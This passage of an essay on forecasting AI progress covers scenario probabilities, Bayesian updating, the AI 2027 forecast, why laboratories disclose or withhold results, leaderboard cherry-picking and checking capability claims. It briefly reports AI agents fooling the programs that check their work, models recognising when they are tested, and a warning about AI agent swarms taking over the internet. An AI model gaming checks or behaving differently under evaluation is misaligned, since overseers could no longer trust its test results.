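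**Acceleration through AI research.** This scenario depends on a loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Naam considers the loop too weak to sustain itself, but Amodei expects it to work, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model of the loop, even partial automation speeds up progress, and the time from slightly helpful AI to full automation of research could shrink to a few years. Growth can then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In theory, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In any real system, some limit slows growth before then and bends the curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows where the bend is.

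The loop is hard to measure because the most obvious indicator, the share of research that AI does, could rise a lot without any acceleration. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may now be needed just to keep the old pace. This scenario differs from steady progress in predicting that models will improve faster, by more than extra spending would explain. Outsiders have seen little data on this apart from METR's study of Anthropic.

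Acceleration could be gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects each large speed-up to follow a smaller, visible one. He expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one. Others think the important part of the acceleration could happen inside a laboratory before any product appears. The two sides would disagree about what the public sees in the year before a large speed-up.

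**Strong models, slow social effect.** *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that organisations, regulators and the physical world will determine how quickly AI affects society. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. On this view, models may become extremely capable while most jobs change gradually.

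The evidence so far is consistent with several scenarios. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, yet research on Danish workers found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. Hobbs and colleagues compare it with trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. All of these results involve tools that are now well out of date. Slow growth in productivity statistics also does little to distinguish the scenarios, because even a transformative technology starts slowly while firms reorganise around it.

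The reverse combination, slow progress with a large social effect, deserves more attention. A plateau in the best models wouldn't stop the cost of running today's models from falling. If that cost falls by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, work that takes $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

### Making the scenarios comparable

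Probabilities can only add up to 100% if the scenarios exclude one another, and the four positions above don't. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about society however fast the models improve. The simplest fix is to ask separately how fast capabilities will advance and how fast they will affect society, and to estimate the second for each answer to the first.

Scenarios defined by descriptive words also cause trouble. In the OECD paper's "Progress Continues" scenario, AI systems in mid-2030 complete 24-day software tasks half the time. Hobbs and colleagues got this figure by extending the trend as of late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. Reaching 24 days by mid-2030 from there would require a doubling only every nine or ten months if a day means 24 hours, or every thirteen months if it means eight. In METR's slowest fit, the horizon doubles about every six and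 a half months. Within months of the paper's publication, "Progress Continues" therefore implied a marked slowdown.

A forecaster can avoid this by defining the scenarios with thresholds, for example for how much the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score of any publicly available model will rise in the next 12 months. A rise of less than 10 points would count as slowing, 10 to 20 as steady, and more than 20 as faster. By the five-point rule of thumb, METR's three doubling times correspond to about 9, 14 and 20.5 points a year, so one falls in each range.

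The starting probabilities, or priors, come from the baseline. The trend since 2023 was the best starting point, so the steady range gets the largest share, say 50%, with 25% on either side. These are round numbers for illustration, and a forecaster with reason to think one side more likely than the other should give it a larger share. There is some reason to favor the faster side. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting exercise run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both professional forecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. On one mathematics test, the actual score was far into the upper tail of their predictions.

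The causal stories behind the scenarios leave gaps, even though the numerical ranges don't. The index might rise 15 points because models got better at tests and at little else, or training might stop because a government banned it. So the list needs one more entry, "none of these", with a probability of perhaps 10%. This entry matters when something happens that no scenario predicted. Suppose an event had an average probability of only about 1.5% under the named scenarios, and the forecaster thinks it would have been 20% likely in a world she hadn't described. The probability of "none of these" then rises from 10% to 60%, and she should write new scenarios. The 20% is a guess, since it's hard to say how likely something is in a world one hasn't thought of.

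Before looking at new results, the forecaster lists observations that would be more likely under some scenarios than others. Useful examples include a failure to improve at the next scale of training run, or a gain in the index much larger than training spending would explain. A rise in the index after a large increase in training spending is only slightly useful, and a laboratory releasing an impressive model is useless because it is expected under all of the scenarios.

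### An update with numbers

Suppose the top score on the index rises by six points in the first three months of the year, when the normal pace of 14 points a year would give 3.5. The forecaster puts the probability of such a jump at 0.1 if progress is slowing, 0.3 if it is steady and 0.6 if it is faster. The percentages below leave out "none of these", which doesn't distort them much if the jump is about as likely under that scenario as it is on average under the other three.

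| | Slowing | Steady | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index over the year | under 10 points | 10 to 20 points | over 20 points |
| Probability before | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of the jump | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The two multiplied | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Probability after | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| After counting the same jump twice | 2% | 33% | 65% |

The products add up to 0.325, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. Faster progress is now as likely as steady progress, and slowing has lost about two thirds of its probability. The 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are judgements, so it's worth changing them to see how much the result depends on them. If the jump had a probability of 0.45 under faster progress instead of 0.6, steady progress would have stayed more likely, at 52% to 39%.

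The last row shows a common mistake, counting the same evidence twice. A week after the index moves, a newspaper uses the same scores to report that AI is improving at record speed. The forecaster applies the likelihoods 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 again and becomes 65% sure of the fast scenario. Once the jump had happened, though, a story about it was nearly certain in all three scenarios, so the second likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probabilities should stay where they were.

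Often the second report is partly new, for example when another benchmark tests the same model on different tasks. The update then depends on how probable the second result was in each scenario, given the first result. If those probabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, the scenarios' probabilities shift slightly, from 8, 46 and 46% to 7, 45 and 48%.

Documents about the future of AI often depend on each other in this way, so there are fewer independent analyses than documents. According to another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, the International AI Safety Report presents four scenarios that draw on the OECD's analysis. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank members of the safety report's writing team for their input. The four scenarios in the safety report and the OECD's analysis therefore count as one piece of analysis, or slightly more than one.

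The main finding of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. The review describes these methods as independent, but it also warns that forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Metaculus forecasters and survey respondents can also read about each other's predictions. Investment isn't independent evidence either, because some of the companies that spend the most also publish the earliest dates. The agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence for earlier dates, but much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

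Once the scenarios have weights, the forecaster can answer other questions by taking a weighted average across the scenarios. Suppose the chance that an AI system completes a several-week software project on its own next year is 20% under slowing, 50% under steady progress and 80% under faster progress. The overall chance is 50% with the original weights and 62% with the weights after the jump. It would be 69% with the weights produced by double counting.

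The same calculation applies to the question about society. If the chance that AI has no visible effect on national productivity by 2030 is 90%, 70% and 50% in the three cases, the overall chance falls from 70% to 62% after the jump. Someone can therefore change their mind a lot about the models but only modestly about the economy, taking the acceleration seriously while still expecting most offices to look familiar in 2030.

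### Detail makes a story convincing and less likely

A scenario with names, months and a chain of causes is easier to believe than "progress slows", but each added detail makes it less probable, because it is another thing that has to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. No single step looks doubtful, so a reader who checks them one by one will accept the whole story.

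"The Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, combines several predictions. In 2026, models still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data slows progress, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. American investment stalls while Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 the focus has shifted to small, cheap models that run locally. If someone gives a plateau of any kind a 20% chance, the chance of this specific one, including the developments in Europe, must be lower. Continued growth in American investment would be evidence against this scenario, but little evidence against a plateau in general.

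People sometimes also make the mistake in the other direction, dismissing a whole class of outcomes because they can refute the one version they have read. A detailed story about runaway AI research might have only a 2% chance of coming true, but there may be forty other routes to a similar outcome. The remedy is to assign the probability to the broad class and treat the detailed story as one example of it.

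Detail is still useful. Writing down what happens each month forces an author to notice that a data centre needs a power station before it can open, or that a rival company would react. It also produces predictions that can turn out to be wrong, which most vague scenarios don't.

### AI 2027

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, until its progress is far ahead of what outsiders can see. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up today's methods will lead to AGI.

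The dates came from a separate timeline model by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a leading laboratory's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One method started from METR's time horizons, assumed the horizon such a coder would need, and counted the doublings in between. The other estimated when models would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, then added time for the gap between passing the benchmark and doing the job. Both methods ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

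In some runs of the time-horizon method, the doubling time stayed constant. In others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and much of the later argument was about this assumption. If the first doubling takes D months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × D

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This was one of the blogger titotal's main objections in a long critique published in June 2025. He argued that such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of how good the models are at the start. He also argued that the curve matched METR's earlier measurements poorly and that the forecast gave little evidence for choosing it.

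The arithmetic supports him on the starting point. If the superhuman coder is ten doublings away, and today's models are really a thousand times worse than believed, the correction adds about ten more doublings. With a constant doubling time of four and a half months, that delays the coder by 45 months. With the shrinking doubling time, the delay is about ten months. The second forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, since a thousandfold error in its main measurement hardly changes it.

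Lifland accepted some of the errors and corrected the model, but he and his colleagues still expect growth in time horizons to speed up. They argue that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one, so the last doublings should be easier than the early ones. This is a sensible argument for some acceleration, but the 10% figure doesn't follow from it. Hobbs and colleagues use the same figure for the OECD's accelerating scenario.

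In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later. The date moved mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's own date moved from about 2027 to about 2030 around the same time. They also complain that influential AI forecasts usually come from single teams and that hardly anyone tries to reproduce them. The critique of *AI 2027* was an exception, written by a blogger who worked through the forecast's code.

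Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on the things they could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 35 months, so the coder would arrive in about March 2028. This one-year delay is small compared with the disagreement between Kokotajlo and LeCun.

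The grade is less informative than it seems, though, partly because the authors marked their own work. *AI 2027* and a steady-progress forecast also predicted fairly similar things for 2025, because the fictional company's AI had barely begun to speed up its research by then. Results that both forecasts expected can't do much to show which is right, and the scenario's distinctive claims concern 2027 and after. The first year did test the scenario's starting speed, which was somewhat too high.

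The critique removed one reason for believing in a particular date, but it didn't make acceleration improbable. A forecaster who had raised her probability for the fast scenario to 60% because of the timeline model should have gone back to her earlier estimate.

### Actions that hold up in every scenario

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should favour investments that are valuable whatever happens: technical expertise inside the state, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They separate these from policies that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make most sense if it is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs relies on having time to react. Anyone choosing such a policy should state the timing they are assuming.

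The argument for erring towards early dates is that being unprepared could be disastrous, whereas a testing institute built too soon would still be useful. But premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, a loss that can't be measured. The possibility of disaster can also be used to justify almost any further spending on precaution.

I mostly agree with sceptics who say that people often look for robust actions to avoid forecasting, because choosing which scenarios an action should be robust against already requires a judgement about their probability.

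 No ministry plans for AI research ending next spring, and the reason is that nobody thinks it likely.

The RAND list isn't robust in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of its preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines. Suppose a testing institute costs $100 million and needs several years to become useful. It would be worth $150 million if progress slows, $200 million if progress stays steady, and nothing if progress speeds up, because it would not be ready in time. With the original weights of 25, 50 and 25%, its expected value is about $138 million, and the government should build it. With the weights updated after the jump in the index, the expected value falls to $104 million, which barely covers the cost. The forecaster who counted the jump twice would put it at $68 million and cancel the project.

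## Why laboratories announce what they do and how much to discount it

A forecaster deciding how much to believe a laboratory's announcement needs to estimate how likely the laboratory would have been to make it if the claim were false. That depends on what the laboratory gains and risks by making the announcement.

### Reasons to talk and reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason laboratories announce their work is money. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Media reports cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* put the company's possible value at its stock market listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. If an impressive launch raised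 that value by 1%, shareholders would gain at least $15 billion.

Announcements also help laboratories compete with rivals and recruit researchers, many of whom want to work on the best models. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the minimum time a computer needs to solve certain problems. thezvi notes that Anthropic posted its own disproof, which Anthropic dated to 16 October. If a laboratory spends another month checking a result, a rival may publish it first.

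The same companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A competitor who learns that a method works can skip the years it took to find that out. Describing a model's hacking ability may attract thieves, and describing its dangers may attract regulators or frighten the public. Speaking up can also bring political trouble. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa decisions as possible results of the company's public positions.

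These motives apply to particular capabilities, so a laboratory can exaggerate one and hide another. The Chinese company Moonshot published very good benchmark results for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model but said it had deliberately kept the model weaker at offensive hacking than it could have been. A reader who discounts everything a laboratory publishes by the same amount, such as a fifth, will overestimate some capabilities and underestimate the ones it conceals.

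### What silence reveals

Suppose a laboratory has a whole-number test score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. It can publish the score with proof or say nothing, and it wants outsiders to think the score is high. If it always stayed silent, outsiders would guess the average, 3, so it would do better to publish a 4 or a 5. Once outsiders expect that, they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, and guess 2. The laboratory then does better to publish a 3 as well, which lowers the guess after silence to 1.5. That gives it a reason to publish a 2, so silence can only mean a 1.

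The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and commentators on AI often use it. In October 2026, thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was almost certainly no match for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would be hearing a lot about it. That was a reasonable inference about Argon, but Google's silence about Argon's strengths was no evidence about Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced at about the same time and which went to the top of a leading benchmark index.

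The argument works only if outsiders know that the laboratory has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, a laboratory can hide a bad score by staying silent. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory never ran the test. Outsiders who hear nothing and reason correctly will guess about 2.6, since there may be no score to report. A laboratory with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 1 or a 2 stays silent because outsiders will guess higher than its real score.

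A laboratory may also keep a good result secret because publishing it would give away trade secrets. If that loss is worth 1.8 points to the laboratory, it will still publish a 5, because the 3.2 it nets is better than the 3 that outsiders would guess if it always kept quiet. Outsiders who know that it publishes only 5s will take silence to mean anything from 1 to 4 and guess 2.5. The laboratory therefore won't publish a 4, which would net only 2.2.

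All of this assumes that the laboratory wants to look capable. If it would rather look harmless, as it might in front of a regulator, its silence about a score suggests that the score was high.

Outsiders also have to be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are. They gave one player a secret whole number from 1 to 5 to report truthfully or withhold. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first earned more for a higher one.

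Informed players reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected guessers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if informed players withhold only 1s and 2s, the right guess after silence is 1.5. A guess of 2.5 is one point too high, which benefits the informed players.

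A number game is very different from a product launch, but readers of AI news are probably worse off than the guessers, because nobody tells them after each announcement what the laboratory left out.

### Claims that nobody can check

So far we have assumed that the laboratory can hide its score but not lie about it. But companies offer no proof for much of what they say about their models. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed unproven claims like these in 1982. Suppose a model's true ability is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the laboratory wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If outsiders believed exact figures, the laboratory would add 10 to the true one, so outsiders can't take exact figures at face value.

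Vague statements can carry some information. In this example, the laboratory can credibly send at most two messages, "weak" for an ability below 30 and "strong" for anything above it. Outsiders guess 15 when they hear "weak" and 65 when they hear "strong". When the ability is exactly 30, the laboratory wants them to guess 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to move the boundary.

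If the laboratory wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers can learn nothing from what it says. A phrase such as "our most capable model yet" is therefore weak evidence, because the laboratory would use it for almost any model it was willing to sell. A claim is more informative if the laboratory proves it or would be penalized for lying.

### How much to discount

Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can do some particular task. She expects the laboratory to announce the ability with probability 0.9 if the model has it and 0.3 if it doesn't, perhaps because staff misread a test or because marketing gets carried away. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an announcement is

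0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

If a false claim would seriously harm the laboratory, she might lower the 0.3 to 0.05. The same announcement then raises her probability to 89%. The table also covers a capability that the laboratory usually keeps secret, and shows what she should believe if no announcement comes.

| | Announced if true | Announced if false | Belief after announcement | Belief after silence |
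|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch claim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% | 6% |
| False claims are costly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 89% | 4% |
| Laboratory usually hides it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 63% | 27% |

If a laboratory would have advertised an ability, such as skill at chess, its silence is strong evidence that a new model lacks it. Silence is hardly any evidence against an ability the laboratory would have hidden, such as skill at breaking into power stations.

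The probabilities are guesses, and the most important is the 0.3 chance that the laboratory would make the claim if it were false. If she put that chance at 60%, the announcement would raise her estimate only from 30% to 39%. The chance should be low when customers can try the model the same day or a computer can check the result, and higher when the only penalty is embarrassment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in an October 2025 post that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems, and he deleted the post after a mathematician objected.

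### The best of many tries

Even a truthful score can mislead if the laboratory chose it from many. Suppose a company tests several versions of a model that are all equally good, and the scores differ only by luck. The best of two scores will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 10 about 1.5, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Most of the increase comes from the first few versions.

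*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were making such choices on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many model versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

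*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of the effect of luck, in which two identical copies of one model were entered on LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operators, points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would then gain roughly 22 points by luck.

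LMArena's own estimate of the gain is lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 10-point advantage wins 51.4% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. That is a trivial difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places where the ranking is crowded.

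The larger figures in the dispute come from a simulation. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The first figure implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second implies about 27, so the two can't come from the same assumptions. Both standard deviations are well above the noise in the votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the versions.

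*Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation from LMArena's side, argues that real differences between versions are no problem, because helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is right for someone who only wants to know which model Arena visitors prefer, but the version that wins on Arena may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, so a company that released the second instead of the first would gain 38 points on the leaderboard, perhaps without any improvement in general ability.

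Companies can also train models to do well on a particular test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena site.

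Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena did promise that when a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site will label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. New votes dilute the luck in the old ones, but a score based only on votes cast after release would contain none of the luck that comes from picking the highest-scoring version.

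The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response ignored the withheld scores, which would have shown how well each company was really doing. They would also help a forecaster, who could judge the quality of a company's typical attempt from all twenty-seven scores. The best score mostly shows what the company chose to release.

### Counting the failures

Mathematics shows the same problem more clearly, because a proof is either right or wrong, but outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed and so usually can't calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that people announce AI's successes and leave out its failures.

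To address this, they set the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of the hundreds of mathematical questions Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled any of the conjectures, and it settled 2.

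Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model settled five conjectures, one of which dates from 1931. A company could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five famous open problems, which would have given readers a very different impression from "3% under a fixed budget".

The success rate also varied between conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and two others in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and settled none of them.

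Failed attempts also cost money. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. In that run, a mistake about prices gave GPT-6 Astra nearly twice the intended budget, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded from the score a third conjecture that it settled for $405. The extra $200,000 or so therefore added only two conjectures to the three settled in the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that AI breakthroughs of this kind are real but still fairly uncommon.

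That conclusion was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI's choice of what to publish matters less here than usual, because the list of 68 was already public. Whatever OpenAI left out, at least 17 had become possible to solve by then. That count doesn't show what the proofs cost or how often attempts failed, so it can't replace the 3%.

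### Is fear a form of advertising?

Laboratories also announce that their models are dangerous, and critics have long suspected that these warnings are a sales pitch. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible paragraphs, because it feared misuse. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by holding GPT-2 back, since it wasn't selling the model.

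Political figures have since made the same charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that would favour his company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fear. A year later President Trump called the warnings a hoax, and Chinese state media called them a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

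Anthropic uses fear in its advertising, but fear is apparently not an obviously better way to sell AI than the promise of leisure. *Anthropic Says the House Is on Fire* (Wright, 2026) describes the company's World Cup commercial, which opens with a burning house, includes what looks like a photograph of military graves, and ends in cautious hope. Many viewers found it tasteless or disturbing. That summer, the Chinese company Alibaba advertised its new model by showing people fishing and playing tennis while the AI worked.

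A warning can also attract staff. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. But a sincere warning can still benefit a company, so showing that Anthropic benefits doesn't settle what its leaders believe.

What companies give up is better evidence than what they announce. Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools in certain offensive operations. Moonshot released a model with weaker hacking skills than it could have offered, even though some customers would have paid for stronger ones. Advertising alone doesn't easily explain either choice.

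Other choices count against the companies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next level of safety protections before releasing a model that needed the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without having fully done so. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and had set thresholds for the next level. In September 2026 it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei called for slowing the frontier. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one sample week in July.

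Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a laboratory's warnings are sincere. She thinks a sincere laboratory would warn the public 90% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time, so a warning raises her belief only to 60%. The laboratory then holds back a finished model for six months. If she would expect such a delay from 40% of sincere laboratories and 5% of cynical ones, her belief rises to 92%. But a company that lacks the chips to serve a model would have to delay it anyway, and might call the delay caution. If accounting for this changes her estimates to 50% and 25%, her belief should rise only to 75%.

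A company's private documents would be better evidence of whether its warnings about AI are advertising than further public statements would be. If its executives worry about the same dangers in internal messages, the warnings are much less likely to be advertising. They are more likely to be advertising if they cluster before funding rounds, or if the company supports only rules that burden its rivals.

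Forecasters also have to separate sincerity from accuracy. OpenAI's staff may have been sincere about GPT-2 and still have overestimated what people would do with it.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements of important facts in it, and over omissions that make it misleading. The State of AI argues that this changes the meaning of Anthropic's warnings, because the company risked little by talking about extinction until it did so under legal liability.

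This argument has some merit, but liability mostly discourages companies from leaving risks out, not from overstating them. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company omitted, but they have little reason to sue over one that it described and that never arrived. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic had also warned of catastrophe for years, so it could hardly have left that warning out of the prospectus. Because the prospectus largely repeats the old warning, a forecaster who treats it as new evidence counts the same warning twice.

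The list is still unusual. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, while the list in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, takes up only 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Few companies, if any, have told investors that their product might contribute to human extinction.

Anthropic nonetheless described the dangers of AI more mildly to investors than it did elsewhere. In September its chief executive, Amodei, had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. In the prospectus, the company writes of AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". According to Newsbeast, the company attributes the warning about humanity's survival to researchers and policymakers, although Amodei is among the best-known people giving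 it. thezvi, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought the company was playing down the danger quite a lot.

This is some evidence against one version of the advertising theory. If fear made the company look powerful and therefore valuable, we would expect Anthropic to have used more of it with prospective shareholders. The filing is weaker evidence against Sacks's version, in which the fear is aimed at the regulator.

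In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow the pace of research. But by thezvi's account, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus depends on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company also won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A forecaster who had read only the essay would expect Anthropic to slow down sooner than one who had also read the prospectus.

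Claims that make a business look good deserve more trust in a prospectus than in an advertisement, because investors sue over such claims. In its prospectus, Anthropic boasts that businesses have adopted Claude faster than any other technology in history. But it also tells investors that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, a caution that launch announcements rarely include.

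The most useful admission for forecasters was already in the September draft. Anthropic wrote that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety, and that people may discover some of their capabilities only after release. So when Anthropic doesn't mention a dangerous ability, it may be hiding it, may have tested for it and found nothing, or may not know whether the model has it.

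## Checking a particular claim of a new capability

A laboratory's motives give a forecaster a starting guess about an announcement, but the details of the claim usually matter more, and she can look up many of them in a few minutes. It makes sense to start with the wording, so that she tests the claim the laboratory actually made. She should then ask who ran the test, what harness and budget they used, how many attempts the model got, and how much people helped. She should also ask whether the model had already seen the answers and whether anyone outside the company can use the model. Reproducing the result comes last because it can take outsiders weeks.

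### What the words claim

According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven more. The wording alone should have raised doubts, because "found solutions" can mean locating existing solutions as well as working out new ones. Thomas Bloom replied that "open" in his catalogue of these problems only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed.

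To avoid being misled by such an announcement, a reader can restate it as a sentence that is either true or false, such as "GPT-5 wrote correct proofs of ten statements that nobody had proved before". On the day of the post, 10% would have been a generous probability for that sentence, because few people credited language models with even one such proof and Weil was claiming ten without showing any. The weaker claim that GPT-5 had been useful to people working on the problems had a probability of about 90%. After Bloom's reply, the ten new proofs were very unlikely, but it was nearly certain that GPT-5 had been useful, since finding scattered papers helps mathematicians.

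By January 2026, three months after Weil's post, people and AI working together had solved previously open Erdős problems, according to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the proof-checking language Lean. So it would have been a mistake to conclude that AI couldn't solve problems of this kind.

### Who ran the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. Earlier models had scored about 2%. OpenAI had run the test itself. A month later outsiders learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and answers, although Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them.

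When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The gap with OpenAI's December result has several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used a better harness in December and let the model do more computing per question. The released model was a different version, adapted for everyday use. Epoch AI also used a later and larger set of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's result.

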